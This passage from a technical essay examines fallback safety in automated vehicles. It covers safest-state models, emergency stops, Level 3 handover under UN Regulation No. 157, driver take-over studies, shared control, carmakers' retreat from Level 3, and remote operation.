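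The safest possible state then follows. Call the current state σ, and let *R*(σ) be the set of all states the car can reach from it without any new endangerment. A state σ′ in this set is a safest possible state if

there is no σ″ in *R*(σ) with σ′ ≺ σ″.

In other words, no available remedy leads anywhere better. Because the order leaves pairs unranked, there can be several safest possible states at once.

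Like a minimal risk condition (MRC), "safest possible" is a weaker standard than "safe". If no remedy is available, the current state is by definition the safest possible one, even if a hazard is active. *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles* (Gleirscher, 2017) provides an absolute standard by defining a safe state as one whose risk stays below a fixed budget, which amounts to an accepted risk threshold.

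The formula also makes the argument for sharing the work precise. Removing the driver's actions from the model can only shrink *R*(σ), so the best remaining state may be as good as before but cannot be better. It is worse if only the driver had a remedy for some hazard. The same holds for removing the road environment's actions.

Gleirscher and Kugele list example remedies for four kinds of trouble. When a vehicle subsystem fails, the vehicle can use built-in fault tolerance, the driver can carry out a controlled shutdown, and the road environment can help with digital signs and radio messages. When the driver makes a mistake, the vehicle provides passive safety, which includes seat belts, and people can react safely if the situation is still controllable. When an unforeseen obstacle appears, the vehicle has an emergency braking assistant, the driver can brake or steer around the obstacle,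 and signs or messages can give warning. When someone attacks the vehicle's computers, the vehicle has security measures, and people can again react safely if the situation allows it.

So every kind of trouble on the list has a remedy outside the vehicle. But for the road environment, the list includes only information. It omits gaps in traffic, hard shoulders and recovery crews, so it probably understates what the surroundings contribute.

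The model depends on engineers identifying the right hazards, and its size is a practical problem. In a 2017 study, Gleirscher combined ten factors, including bad weather, low fuel and an inattentive driver, which produced 7,128 states with 51,984 transitions between them. Considering only the direct ways into a dangerous state reduced this to 112 states and 372 transitions. Gleirscher and Kugele offer a way of organising the problem, with one worked example, but they did not try their planner in a vehicle.

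### A sensor fault at a tunnel exit

In that example, a car on autopilot is taking an exit inside a tunnel at 30 to 90 km/h. The driver is properly seated, and there is a crossing ahead. Gleirscher and Kugele introduce three hazards one at a time.

The first hazard is the failure of a sensor that the autopilot needs. The car can then fall back to ordinary driver assistance (adaptive cruise control and lane keeping) or bring the driver in, with or without some of that assistance still running. The second hazard is a software fault in lane keeping, which the fallback relies on. In the model, if both faults are active and nobody deals with them, the result is a fatal high-speed collision. The third hazard is that the driver reacts more slowly because they have looked to the side and let go of the wheel.

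| Hazard | Mitigation | What the driver must do |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot sensor fault | Fall back to driver assistance | Supervise it, as with any Level 2 feature |
| Autopilot sensor fault | Switch off cruise control and bring the driver in | Drive, with the remaining assistance |
| Autopilot sensor fault | Shut down the autopilot and hand over | Drive |
| Lane-keeping software fault | Switch off the assistance and warn | Notice the warning and drive |
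| Lane-keeping software fault | Switch everything off and hand over at once | Drive immediately |
| Lane-keeping fault with slowed driver reactions | Warn and make a normal stop | Nothing, if the stop succeeds |

Only the last mitigation works without the driver. The first leaves the car at Level 2, so somebody still has to watch the road, even though the vehicle seems to carry out this mitigation by itself and Gleirscher and Kugele do not treat it as a handover.

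If only the sensor fault has occurred, one of the safest possible states is that the driver has taken over and some assistance remains on. Gleirscher and Kugele rate the risk there as marginal because driver assistance can no longer cause the fatal collision. That rating assumes that the person at the wheel is driving. For the third hazard, they list states that combine slow reactions with the faults and with the fallback to assistance, but not with a completed handover to the driver. They therefore leave out a distracted person who has just received control of the car, the case in which the handover itself is most dangerous. The 2017 study comes closer to covering this case because it includes bad driving as a cause of near-collisions whenever a person is operating the vehicle.

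The normal stop works without the driver but depends on the surroundings, because the car would come to rest at or near a tunnel exit with a crossing ahead, and the drivers behind would have to see it in time. A digital sign at the tunnel entrance could help here, but none of the mitigations in the example comes from the road environment.

The probabilities in the example are illustrative and do not come from measurements. Gleirscher and Kugele put the chance of the sensor fault at 0.01, the software fault at 0.02 and a successful shutdown with handover at 0.50, marking each "e.g.".

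### What each party adds to the chance of success

A simpler calculation shows how the contributions combine. Suppose a Level 3 car issues a take-over request, and the user takes over successfully with probability *q*. If not, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM). This works only if the manoeuvre is sound, with probability *m*, and the surroundings accommodate it, with probability *e*, for instance because the following drivers brake in time. The chance of success is

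*S* = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *m* × *e*.

With the invented values *m* = 0.97 and *e* = 0.99, the results are as follows.

| Take-over success *q* | Overall success *S* | Failures per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.996 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.980 | 20 |
| 0 (no driver) | 0.960 | 40 |

The car's own manoeuvre already works 96% of the time, but a driver who responds nine times out of ten cuts the remaining failures to a tenth. The manufacturer of a driverless car cannot make up this difference by improving the car alone, because even a perfect manoeuvre (*m* = 1) gives only 0.990 if *e* stays at 0.99. To reach 0.996 without a driver, both *m* and *e* would have to rise to about 0.998.

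Improvements to the vehicle still matter, most of all when there is no driver. Raising *m* from 0.97 to 0.98 prevents about one failure per 1,000 requests when *q* is 0.9, and about ten without a driver.

The formula overstates the driver's contribution in two ways. It counts every successful take-over as a safe outcome, although a person who has taken over also needs room in the traffic. It also assumes that a failed take-over leaves the car no worse off, but the car uses up road while it waits for a response, and a startled user may grab the wheel and spoil a manoeuvre that would have worked. Handover experiments can estimate *q*, but they also need to record these partly successful take-overs.

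### When one cause weakens several parties

Multiplying probabilities also assumes that the failures are independent. In the tunnel example, two independent faults have a joint probability of 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 with Gleirscher and Kugele's placeholder values. If water in a shared connector causes every sensor fault and damages the lane-keeping computer each time, the joint probability is 0.01, fifty times as high.

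A common cause can also affect the user and other drivers as well as the vehicle. Fog weakens the lidar, which Ackermann counts as a fault because the loss can spread through everything that relies on the sensor. The same fog limits what a user can see when looking up from a book, and it hides the stopped car from the drivers behind.

Suppose fog lowers *q* from 0.9 to 0.7, *m* from 0.97 to 0.85 and *e* from 0.99 to 0.90. The formula then gives *S* = 0.93, or about 70 failures per 1,000 requests instead of 4. Lowering only *q* would give 12 failures, only *m* 16, and only *e* 13. An engineer who added the three separate increases to the original 4 would expect about 33 failures, less than half the combined figure. The combined figure is higher because each party is meant to catch another's failures, and fog makes all of them worse at this at the same time.

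Averages can hide this. If a tenth of all take-over requests come in fog, the average values are *q* = 0.88, *m* = 0.958 and *e* = 0.981, and the formula gives about 7 failures per 1,000. Calculating the clear and foggy cases separately gives nearly 11. The share of requests in fog may be much larger than a tenth, since fog is a reason for a car to leave its ODD.

Törngren and colleagues make it a design principle that the main driving channel and its backup should not fail from the same cause. The principle also applies to people. Even an alert remote operator is a poor backup in fog if they see the road through the car's own cameras. A roadside radar or a police officer beside the car provides a different view. Similarly, a citywide power cut can knock out the traffic signals and flood remote staff with calls at the same time.

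### How far a vehicle can manage alone

Some engineers have tried to make the vehicle depend on others as little as possible. *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) reports that much of the earlier research dealt with single, mild faults that left the car drivable, and lacked a complete system for diagnosing and handling different types of fault. *Approach to Maintain a Safe State of an Automated Vehicle* describes a more general framework for keeping a vehicle safe despite system failures. The framework met its safety requirements when applied to two different vehicle architectures.

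The most obvious way to increase self-sufficiency is to install a second complete automated driving system (ADS). Ackermann sees two limits to this. If the first system meets a situation that its designers never foresaw, the second will probably not interpret it correctly either, because the designers would have built any such ability into both. Once the second system has taken over, it also has no backup, so the car still has to end its trip.

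Ackermann's alternative is Safe Halt, the UNICARagil backup that follows an emergency path planned in advance. The car brakes sharply to a low speed, creeps along the path and stops gently at the end. Safe Halt needs less equipment and testing than a full ADS because it doesn't have to plan a route or finish the trip. With its own sensors, it can work even if the main software loses all planning and nearly all perception.

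Ackermann installed Safe Halt in the project's prototype vehicles and tested it on a closed site. In each run, the vehicle started from a standstill, reached about walking pace and followed a path roughly 30 metres long towards the edge of the lane. It stopped in front of a soft target shaped like the rear of a car and drove on when the testers pulled the target aside. Safe Halt also responded to a real BMW i3, and it generally issued a new trajectory within a tenth of a second of the last one. Ackermann tried the more critical manoeuvres only in simulation.

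These results show that the backup can follow a prepared path and react to obstacles at low speed. They do not cover switching from normal driving to Safe Halt while the car is moving, as a real failure would require. Ackermann recommends a further study in public traffic.

Two of the project's requirements, both concerning the car's surroundings, remained open. The researchers had not fully tested the hazard lights and other warnings to people nearby. They also had not built the signal that would report the end of the manoeuvre, because the project had not identified anyone to receive it.

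Ackermann first hypothesised that Safe Halt would make the ADS fail-safe "without any limitations", but later revised this. Safe Halt needs the steering, the brakes, the path-following controller and the estimate of the car's own movement to keep working through any fault. If the position estimate is too poor, the car has to brake where it is. Safe Halt also cannot recognise traffic lights or apply priority rules, so the main software must plan an emergency path that avoids signals and follows those rules. Ackermann also assumes that the car creeps slowly enough not to need a precise prediction of what other road users will do. In the UNICARagil design, a remote operator can take control at the end of the manoeuvre and decide what to do next.

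Beyerer and colleagues consider a much more severe fault, the loss of every electrical and electronic component. No computer can plan anything after such a failure, so their system plans the braking beforehand. Several times a second during normal driving, a planning unit calculates how hard the car should brake if everything failed within the next quarter of a second, and sets a hydraulic valve to match. If the power fails, that valve keeps its setting, and a second valve, which the electronics had held shut, springs open and releases stored pressure to the brakes.

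How hard an automated vehicle should brake depends on the situation. Gentler braking can be safer on a wet road or when another car is close behind, but a vehicle about to cross the path of oncoming traffic should stop at once.

As the car approaches a railway crossing, the best plan changes from stopping before the tracks to stopping beyond them. The valve needs about a twentieth of a second to move between the two settings, and a failure during that time could leave the car on the rails. Beyerer and colleagues therefore added a switch that imposes a fixed force, such as full braking, until the valve reaches its new position. With this addition, the planner took around 120 milliseconds per decision on a cheap hobbyist computer. A companion paper, *Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver* (Duerr, Ziehn and colleagues, 2020), describes the planning method.

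Because nothing can correct the car's course after the failure, the system is useful only if engineers can predict where the car will stop. Beyerer and colleagues measured this on closed tracks. In 70 stops from about 30, 50 and 70 km/h, with anti-lock braking and stability control disabled, stopping distances under the same conditions varied by less than 6 metres. In a separate series of 36 stops with the steering held straight, the sideways offset after 90 metres had a standard deviation of just under 1 metre. This is enough to keep most such stops within a motorway lane, but not all.

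The 70 stops took place on a good road surface and the 36 on an uneven fairground, all without other traffic. Beyerer and colleagues also tested the planner in simulations, including a motorway entry and a left turn in a city, where it chose sensible braking forces. They had no realistic model of how other drivers would react, so they could not quantify the safety gained. The planner relies on predictions of other vehicles' positions that were made before the power failed and cannot be updated afterwards. The hazard lights would presumably be out as well.

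The steering is a larger gap because the design needs a mechanical lock to hold the wheel at its current angle, and the researchers had not built one. In the straight-line tests, a person held the wheel instead. Even with a working lock, the car could follow only a circular arc or a straight line.

On a motorway this soon becomes a problem. Suppose the power fails at 130 km/h just as a straight road begins to curve with a radius of 1,000 metres. If the car brakes at 4 m/s², it travels 163 metres and stops about 13 metres off course (163² / 2,000). Braking at 9 m/s² shortens the stop to 72 metres, but the car still ends up 2.6 metres off course, and it has less than a metre to spare on each side of its lane. Beyerer and colleagues intend the lock to give way under moderate force, so that a person at the wheel could steer through the bend. With nobody at the wheel, the outcome would depend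 on whether the next lane was clear or what stood beside the road.

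## The driver as fallback: handover in a Level 3 car

A driver could steer through a bend that a pre-planned emergency stop cannot follow, but in a Level 3 car the driver may be reading when the fault occurs. Before they can help, they have to notice that something is wrong, look up, take hold of the wheel and work out what the traffic is doing.

### From the trigger to stable control

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets international rules for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the user does something else. It divides the events that trigger a handover into planned ones, such as reaching the exit where the user wants to leave the motorway, and unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a lorry. For a planned event, the ADS must issue its take-over request early enough that the car could still stop before the event if the user did not respond.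 For an unplanned event or a failure, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem.

The request to take over must combine a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both. Films and games on the car's own screens must stop at the same time. Stopping them gets the attention of a user watching the built-in display, but not of one reading a book or looking at their own phone.

The user then looks up and reaches for the wheel. Karakaya's doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (2024), collects average times for these steps from experiments by Gold and colleagues (2013) and Kerschbaum and colleagues (2015). The time budget is how long participants had to deal with the situation.

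| Experiment | Time budget | Eyes on the road | Hands on the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues | 5 s | 0.69 s | 1.45 s |
| Gold and colleagues | 7 s | 0.94 s | 1.79 s |
| Kerschbaum and colleagues | 7 s | 0.63 s | 1.27 s |

In Gold and colleagues' experiment, people given two more seconds took longer over both steps. A quick reaction may therefore reflect urgency as much as ability.

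While moving their hands and feet into position, the user also has to understand the scene. Psychologists call this situation awareness and divide it into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. In Karakaya's example, a car ahead is slowing down. One driver may take it for a slow vehicle and ease off a little, while another recognises the end of a traffic jam, brakes hard and warns the cars behind. The same driver may also interpret the same scene differently at different times.

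Stable control comes last and is the hardest step to time. Gold and colleagues counted an intervention as deliberate once the driver had turned the steering wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal by more than 10%, but a startled driver can do either without understanding the situation.

### What Regulation No. 157 requires

The regulation covers speeds up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical separation between the two directions of traffic. It calls the take-over request a "transition demand" and sets a timetable for the steps after it.

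| Time | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Request | The ADS keeps driving. It may slow down but must not stop unless the situation requires it |
| By 4 s | The warning escalates and includes a vibration or another signal the user can feel |
| From 10 s | If the user has not taken over, the ADS starts a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) |
| During the MRM | The ADS aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s², with the hazard lights on except during lane changes |
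| At standstill | The ADS switches off, and the car stays where it is until somebody drives it away |

The clause requires at least ten seconds before the manoeuvre starts but sets no latest time. After a severe failure, the ADS may start it immediately. The ADS may also briefly brake harder than 4 m/s² to rouse the user. A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during an MRM, so the car in the motorway example must be able to head for the hard shoulder, at least when its equipment is working.

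The ADS must also monitor the user. If the user leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, it must issue a take-over request. It must treat the user as unavailable unless at least two separate signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, have shown in the last 30 seconds that the user is available. If the user is unavailable, the ADS issues a warning, followed by a take-over request if the warning has no effect within 15 seconds.

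Under these limits, a user who falls asleep just after giving the last sign of being available could travel for 30 + 15 + 10 = 55 seconds before the car begins its stop, or about two kilometres at 130 km/h. A good camera would detect closed eyes much sooner, and the regulation allows the ADS to react at any time, but it does not require a faster response.

A user can take control by steering firmly enough, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. During a take-over request or an MRM, holding the wheel is enough if the ADS also confirms that the user is attentive. It can check whether the user is looking mainly at the road, is looking at the mirrors, or has turned their head towards the driving task. A camera can detect all of these, but not whether the user has understood what they are looking at.

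These figures come from the version in force since January 2023. According to the summaries in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), four later supplements deal with matters such as data recording, electromagnetic interference and ordinary lane changes, and do not change the timetable. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a fifth supplement among the proposals for a vote in June 2026. It would exempt systems approved under the new UN regulation on automated driving.

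That new regulation, which countries can still reject, is broader. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary from a vehicle security company, explains that if a feature relies on a fallback user, the ADS must verify that the user is ready before transferring control. If nobody is available or the user doesn't respond, the ADS must bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition.

### Nineteen seconds on the motorway

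In the motorway example, the forward radar fails at 130 km/h in rain, and the ADS issues a take-over request. If the user never responds and the car holds its speed for the full ten seconds, it travels about 361 metres. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another nine seconds and 163 metres, so the car stops about 19 seconds and 524 metres after the request.

This car should not hold its speed, because its cameras have a range of only 100 metres. Suppose it starts slowing at 2 m/s² to 90 km/h as soon as it issues the request. It reaches that speed after 5.6 seconds and covers 281 metres in the full ten seconds. Braking to a stop then takes only 78 metres, so the total distance falls from 524 to 359 metres. But for roughly the first four seconds, the car is going too fast to stop within its cameras' range at 4 m/s², and would have to brake harder if something appeared ahead.

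The manufacturer's classification of a fault determines whether the ADS has to wait ten seconds before starting an MRM. Under Regulation No. 157, a single sensor failure counts as severe only if something else also affects safe operation, such as, possibly, rain that shortens the cameras' range. The manufacturer must declare in advance which types of severe failure lead to an immediate MRM, so two cars with the same broken radar could behave differently in the same conditions.

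Delaying the stop gives the user more time to take over and drive on, in which case the car does not have to stop on the motorway. But in the meantime the car may pass the last stretch of hard shoulder before a bridge.

### Taking the wheel and driving well

The largest body of evidence on handover is a meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues (2019). Karakaya reports that the mean take-over time was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car travels 98 metres in the mean take-over time.

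Ten seconds is well above the mean, but the times are heavily skewed. The fastest is only 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, while the slowest is almost 12 above it. In the motorway example, the car would already have stopped before a user who needed 19.79 seconds took over. For safety, the share of users who take more than ten seconds matters more than the average, and it cannot be calculated from the mean and standard deviation.

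Zhang and colleagues found that drivers tended to take over more slowly when they had a larger time budget, were holding a device or had little experience of take-overs. Experiments by Gold (2016) confirmed the effects of time budget and experience, and found that traffic density and the driver's age also affected performance. How long the driver had looked away from the road made little difference.

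Time alone says little about whether a take-over was any good. Researchers therefore also measure how much the car weaves in its lane, how close it comes to other vehicles and how hard the driver brakes and steers. One common measure combines braking and sideways acceleration:

*a* = √(*a*²ₗₒₙg + *a*²ₗₐₜ).

Suppose one driver acts after 1.5 seconds, braking at 6 m/s² while swerving at 5 m/s². The combined acceleration is 7.8 m/s², which may exceed the tyres' grip on a wet road. Another driver waits four seconds, checks the mirror, then brakes at 3 m/s² and steers at 2 m/s², for a combined 3.6 m/s². The first driver takes over faster but less safely, so a manufacturer that tuned its warnings only for fast reactions could end up with more drivers who respond this way.

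Most experiments also used a harsher handover than the one Regulation No. 157 prescribes, in which the ADS keeps driving for at least ten seconds. According to Karakaya, they generally switched the automation off as soon as the request began, so every later movement of the car came from the driver. This makes the results easy to interpret, but they probably exaggerate the danger of a slow response and cannot show what happens when the driver and the ADS both try to control the car.

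Feldhütter (2021) and Jarosch (2020) studied tired drivers partly on public roads, using the Wizard of Oz method, in which a person secretly drives in place of the automation. Participants experience real traffic and boredom, but researchers can hardly stage a dangerous radar failure around other motorists.

### When the user interrupts the automatic stop

In a thesis, Karakaya examined a case that earlier experiments had left out, in which the car carries out an MRM while a capable driver sits at the wheel. Karakaya first asked whether people would agree with the car's choice. Forty-nine participants watched simulated motorway scenes on a laptop and rated 14 manoeuvres. They preferred changing lanes to stopping, and the left lane to the right. If the car had to stop, they wanted it on the hard shoulder. The distance to other vehicles had no significant effect on their answers.

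Stopping in the lane is therefore permissible under the standards but unpopular with the people in the car. In the next study, 56 people in a moving-base driving simulator experienced two minimal risk manoeuvres on a motorway, with an obstacle ahead. One ended in the car's own lane and the other on the hard shoulder. Before the drive, Karakaya used a short quiz to check that participants understood the car's messages. For some of them, the pedals did nothing during the manoeuvre and the steering wheel strongly resisted turning. The others could take control normally.

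Nearly two-thirds of the participants intervened during one of the two manoeuvres, on average about six seconds after the transition began. Most wanted to overtake the obstacle on the left, and only two overtakes used the hard shoulder. Some failed to notice vehicles approaching from behind in the left lane, and four crashed.

The simulated MRM was free of errors, so no participant would have crashed without intervening. Four crashes in 112 manoeuvres is about 3.6%. Applying this rate to the earlier calculation, in which users take over nine times out of ten and about 4 in 1,000 requests end badly, would raise the failures to about 7 in 1,000. Karakaya warns against extrapolating such frequencies to real traffic, and users who have ignored a request for ten seconds may behave differently from alert participants. But the calculation shows how users who usually help can also undo part of the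 car's protection by intervening in an MRM.

Blocking the pedals did not solve the problem. Participants whose pedals were blocked were about as likely to intervene as the others, and some forced the steering wheel until the car went where they wanted. The group with blocked pedals also had more dangerous events in total. Karakaya concludes that blocking would have to include the steering, which requires a car with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels.

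Blocking the user's input completely would be hard to justify in a real car, because the ADS that starts the manoeuvre may itself be at fault. In the motorway example, the user can see through the windscreen what a failed radar cannot detect. Regulation No. 157 lets the user override the system but allows the ADS to weaken or suppress an input that it predicts would cause an imminent collision. This could have prevented the user from pulling out to overtake into the path of a car coming from behind, as long as the rear sensors still worked.

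A less forceful remedy is to help the user decide. For a third study, Karakaya developed a head-up display that overlays markings on the driver's view of the road. The thesis concludes that informing drivers about traffic in the neighbouring lanes can reduce the risk of a collision under certain circumstances. This remedy seems to suit the problem better, since the people who crashed had a reasonable aim but missed one vital fact.

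Users may also be unsure what kind of car they are in. Karakaya cites research by Homans and colleagues (2020) in which drivers thought in terms of three levels of automation instead of SAE International's six, grouping Level 2 with Level 3 and Level 4 with Level 5. Someone who thinks a Level 3 car is Level 2 has good reason to grab the wheel when it starts braking to a stop in the middle of the motorway.

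### Bainbridge's ironies and the automatic stop

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. This usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

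Bainbridge gave several reasons why people are badly placed to do this. Skills fade without practice, yet a take-over usually comes when something has already gone wrong and demands more skill than normal operation. An operator who has not been controlling the process also lacks an up-to-date picture of it, which is why staff in process plants would arrive a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Even a motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

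Level 3 avoids the problem of monitoring by relieving the user of that duty. But it makes it harder for the user to understand the situation when asked to take over, because they have ten seconds to form a picture that took a plant operator at least a quarter of an hour to build. Driving is more familiar than running a refinery, which helps, but Zhang and colleagues' finding about experience supports Bainbridge's point about practice. A good ADS rarely issues an unplanned request to take over, so its users will remain inexperienced at responding to one.

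If a Level 3 car can stop safely without its driver, a slow or confused user may cause some inconvenience, but nobody's life depends on them. Regulation No. 157 requires an MRM whenever the user fails to take over. Karakaya notes that Japan also requires one, and that Honda's Traffic Jam Pilot, a Level 3 system, had to stop automatically. SAE International's definition of Level 3 does not require one, so whether a Level 3 car must be able to stop without its driver depends on the law.

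Even under the regulation, the driver may get less help from the automated driving system (ADS) after a severe failure, when help matters most. The regulation allows that the ADS may no longer meet its requirements at that point, and requires it instead to aim for a safe transfer of control to the driver. A person with no recent practice then takes over the car in its worst condition, which is the problem Bainbridge described. Designers could reduce this problem with more redundancy, but that would make the car more expensive.

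A successful stop also leaves the driver with a difficult task, because it only postpones the handover. In Karakaya's simulator study, most of the participants who let the car stop then pulled out to the left around the obstacle instead of passing it on the hard shoulder, so they had to merge from a standstill with much faster traffic.

### Sharing control instead of handing it over

Huang, Lv and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Machine Adaptive Shared Control for Safe Automated Driving under Automation Degradation*, argue that most faults degrade the automation without stopping it completely. A positioning error may make the car drift out of its lane, and sun glare may make it worse at detecting obstacles. In such cases, they propose moving authority from the automation to the driver gradually as the risk grows, instead of all at once. They still consider an immediate handover necessary after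 a total failure, such as the loss of the power supply.

In their design, the command that reaches the steering and the drive is the sum of two parts:

*u* = *u*ₕ + *u*ₐ,

where *u*ₕ comes from the human and *u*ₐ from the automation. The software predicts where the automation's faulty command would take the car half a second later. It then calculates the risk to the side and the risk ahead and behind, and lowers the upper limit on the automation's share accordingly.

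The sideways risk depends on the distance *d*, in metres, between the predicted position and the edge of the safe area. Close to the edge, with the values Huang and colleagues use, it is

*r* = exp(−*d*²).

The risk is 1 at the edge, 0.78 half a metre away and 0.37 one metre away, and the software sets it to zero once the car is far enough away. The automation's authority therefore falls steeply over the last metre. The software calculates the risk ahead and behind from the distances and speed differences to the surrounding vehicles, weighted by whether the car is keeping its lane or changing lanes.

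Huang and colleagues report that the method effectively compensated for degraded automation in experiments with different driving scenarios. This evidence is encouraging but limited. They observe that other researchers had rarely reported results for shared control in which the human makes up for the machine's weaknesses. Most earlier work assumed that the automation was more reliable than the human.

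The main difficulty at Level 3 is that the user may not be taking part in the driving. In Gold's and Kerschbaum's experiments, the average participant had not looked up after half a second, in which time a car at 130 km/h travels 18 metres. If the automation reduces its share of control while the user is still reading, nobody takes over that share. Shared control can therefore smooth the last part of a handover, once the user is holding the wheel and watching the road, but the ADS has to perform the full driving task until then.

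Confusion over who is steering is also a risk. In Karakaya's study, participants whose steering wheel resisted them were in effect sharing control with a car that was steering a different path, and they had more dangerous events than those who could simply take over. In Huang and colleagues' method, the automation instead gives way to the driver as the risk from its own commands rises. This should work well when the automation is wrong and the driver is right, but less well when a startled driver makes the mistake.

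A further objection comes from Bainbridge, who argued long before such designs existed that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a gradual decline is hard for a person to notice. A car that compensates smoothly for a weakening steering motor may hide the problem until the driver suddenly has most of the work to do. Any form of shared control would therefore need a clear signal when authority starts to shift.

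Regulation No. 157 permits only a small step in this direction. When the user switches the ADS off, the car may gradually withdraw some steering support while the driver gets used to the task, but it must not automatically change to a function that continuously steers or controls the speed. The rule would also exclude an automatic fallback from Level 3 to ordinary driver assistance, like the one Gleirscher and Kugele modelled at the tunnel exit. That removes a useful option when the user is alert, but it prevents a user from believing that the car is still driving after it has dropped to Level 2.

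### Why carmakers are withdrawing Level 3

Mercedes-Benz and BMW, the first carmakers to sell Level 3 systems in Europe, retreated from them in 2026. Their reasons had more to do with money and usefulness than with failed handovers.

Mercedes's Drive Pilot received German approval at the end of 2021 and reached the United States in 2023. According to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, the American version worked only on certain stretches of highway in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), and cost $2,500 a year on top of the hardware. A commuter who used it for 20 minutes on each of 220 working days would have paid about $34 in subscription fees for each hour the system drove. In Germany the system later ran at up to 95 km/h, but S&P Global (2026) reports that conditions and geography still limited its use.

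The revised S-Class appeared in January without Drive Pilot. Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* described this as a temporary end to the only such system in the country. In November, Mercedes's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, acknowledged the system's limited practical use and said that being first with a technology does not mean meeting customers' actual needs, according to *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 快科技.

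BMW has dropped its Personal Pilot system from the facelifted 7 Series. According to S&P Global, its development chief, Joachim Post, said in March that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable, but that BMW would pursue it if a workable business model emerged. Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, confirmed in late November that BMW was citing weak demand while continuing development.

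Stellantis, whose brands include Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, announced in February 2025 that its Level 3 system, AutoDrive, was ready for use, but shelved the programme later that year before selling it. S&P Global's *Stellantis pauses AutoDrive Level 3 program amid high costs and limited demand* attributes the decision to cost, technical challenges and a lack of interest among buyers. 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) reports that the company says the technology is still available.

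Part of the cost comes from the safety requirements. Because the user is allowed to look away, the manufacturer has to pay for redundant equipment, testing of rare situations and part of the legal risk. It can recover that money only from the hours in which the ADS is allowed to drive. Widening the ODD would make the feature more useful, but the car would have to stop safely at higher speeds and in worse weather.

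Karakaya cites a 2023 estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that 4% to 20% of new passenger cars would have Level 3 or higher by 2030. Mercedes and BMW are instead promoting Level 2 systems that work on far more roads. Mercedes's replacement can change lanes, cross junctions and respond to traffic lights in cities, but the driver has to keep watching. This brings back the monitoring task that Bainbridge thought people could not sustain, and the driver has little else to do.

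Mercedes's longer-term plans have changed as well. Earlier in the year, WardsAuto reported that the company was redirecting engineers towards a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h) and a driverless Level 4 system. By November, according to 快科技, it intended to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4. It is already testing S-Class robotaxis in Abu Dhabi with the Chinese software company Momenta, but Burzer does not expect series production of Level 4 cars until after 2030.

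## The remote operator: helping a vehicle that has stopped or is unsure

A Level 4 robotaxi carries no fallback-ready user. When it stops at a blocked street or cannot determine whether it may cross a junction, the only person able to help immediately may be a remote operator in another state or on another continent. Whether the operator is advising the car or driving it determines how much they can do and what happens if the radio link fails.

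### Advising the car or driving it

SAE International distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving by who performs the driving task. A remote assistant gives information or advice when the automated driving system (ADS) meets a situation it cannot manage, and the ADS continues to steer, brake and monitor the road. A remote driver performs some or all of the driving task in real time, usually with a steering wheel and pedals at an operator station. Unlike remote assistance, remote driving does not require the vehicle to have an ADS.

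In February 2026, the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which develops driverless trucks, replied that its staff advise a truck much as a dispatcher advises a human driver. The robotaxi company Motional described a typical request in its reply. A car held up at a crowded pick-up point stops and sends a plan to a remote assistant, who approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage. The ADS checks its surroundings again before moving and does not proceed if something is in the way.

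Delay matters more for remote driving than for remote advice. Suppose pictures take a quarter of a second to reach the operator and commands take as long to return. At 50 km/h, the car travels 7 metres in that half-second, on top of the distance it covers while the operator reacts. A remote driver has to allow for this in every braking decision. Advice that arrives half a second late does little harm, because the ADS is still monitoring the road for hazards, such as a cyclist who appears in the meantime.

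If the connection drops while a remote operator is only advising the car, the automated driving system (ADS) continues to drive. Aurora, for example, designs its trucks to pull off the freeway by themselves if nobody answers a request. If the operator is driving the car remotely, an onboard system has to take over as soon as the link fails.

The simplest response is to brake in a straight line. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier simulation in which several of them tested this on an urban road with another vehicle following. They varied the braking and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that stopping this way was unsafe under their assumptions.

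If two vehicles travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the one behind hits the one in front whenever its driver's reaction time is longer than the time gap between them. For example, a driver following one second behind who takes a second and a half to react will hit the car ahead, however gently it brakes, unless they brake harder than it does.

### Losing the link at a construction site

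A common argument for remote operation is that it can take a car through places its ADS cannot handle. Brettin and colleagues examine this argument using the example of a construction site outside the car's ODD. When the car reaches the site, it calls a remote operator, who guides it through. The ADS then continues alone.

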